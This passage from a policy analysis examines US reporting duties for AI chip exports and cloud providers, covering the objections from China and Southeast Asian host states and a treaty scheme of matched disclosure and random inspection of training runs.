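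China's commerce ministry objected in January 2025 that an earlier American rule on AI exports extended US jurisdiction abroad and obstructed other countries' normal trade with China, according to Shine's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports*. In May, after the United States issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world, the ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. If Beijing took the same view of the November rule, a Malaysian provider could face penalties in China for telling BIS about its Chinese customers, and could lose its supply of American chips if it refused.

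Singapore has been more guarded. Its government said it was studying the rule, had begun talks with American officials, and wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced technology, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Malaysia has a lot of money at stake, having recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data centre investment since 2021. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement.

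These countries could also complain of unequal treatment. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying shipments to American-owned companies there if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that Amazon doesn't need. If this shifts business to American providers, it will also extend Washington's reach over customer records.

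### Would customers go elsewhere?

Chinese developers have moved training abroad before. As the United States tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance began training advanced models on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in the region, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

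Chinese companies also react quickly to the prospect of new rules. In November 2026, when a scandal at Nvidia made tighter controls look likely, they tried to reserve overseas chips, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. The start-up Moonshot reportedly looked for access in European data centres (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*).

But these companies were trying to get chips they couldn't buy at home or expected to lose access to. A reporting duty leaves the chips available, so it gives an ordinary customer less reason to leave. A developer that expects a rival government to read its records has more reason to leave, though it may have no alternative. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Investors nevertheless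 seem to expect some movement towards Chinese suppliers. The Business Times reported that shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November announcement.

Other governments are trying to bring computing under national control with "sovereign clouds", which promise to keep data and operations within a country's borders, but many of the suppliers are American. Amazon planned to spend €7.8 billion on its European version, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Stanford HAI found that such offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI provide more domestic control over infrastructure and data. CIO Dive, reporting on the same study, says they also deepen customers' reliance on these companies. Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 per cent of the investment they examined.

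A few large companies may therefore still hold many of the records, whatever name is on the service. But some sovereign clouds are physically separate from the provider's other systems, so the American head office may not be able to see who the customers are.

Political separation between the United States and China could eventually divide the cloud market more than reporting duties would. Chinese authorities have already told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and American authorities are moving towards keeping Chinese models out of government and companies, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. However, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2025) argue in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* that great-power rivalry has shaped the global networks of American and Chinese cloud data centres less than other forces have.

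### Making the duties more even

A treaty could apply the same duties to every data centre above a certain size, including in-house compute and national clusters. Each government would collect the records under its own law, which answers the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. Developers would also have less reason to switch providers, since any large provider in a member state would have to file the same report.

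Matched disclosure would favour the United States, even though each side would open as many records as the other. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, on about 32,000 H100s, would use 1.6 per cent of China's chip time over that period, but 0.22 per cent of the United States'.

If inspectors choose chip-hours to check at random and their test always exposes a false entry, an American inspector needs about 190 checks in China for a 95 per cent chance of finding the run, while a Chinese inspector needs about 1,350 in the United States. With 190 checks, the Chinese inspector would have about a one in three chance. China could reasonably demand seven times as many checks as it allowed, and many in Congress would surely call that one-sided.

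Host states could relieve some of this tension when customers rent computing abroad. Malaysia could order Aolani to report under Malaysian law and send the same kind of report on American and Chinese customers to a joint secretariat. Neither rival would have to give the other's officials direct access to the provider.

The host's figures would also need checking. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, which Malaysia's figures alone would not have shown.

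Gulf countries could play the same role, but they also depend on American chips. According to The Decoder, in 2024 the US government made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia chips and getting a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. A host that needs American approval for its next chip shipment can't easily refuse if Washington asks for more information about a Chinese customer than the treaty allows.

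The rivals are also recruiting potential host states into separate groups. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, while the United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with partners such as Japan and the UK, the Associated Press reported. For host states to report evenly on both sides, the treaty would have to stop Washington from withholding chips, and Beijing from withholding trade, in response to their reports.
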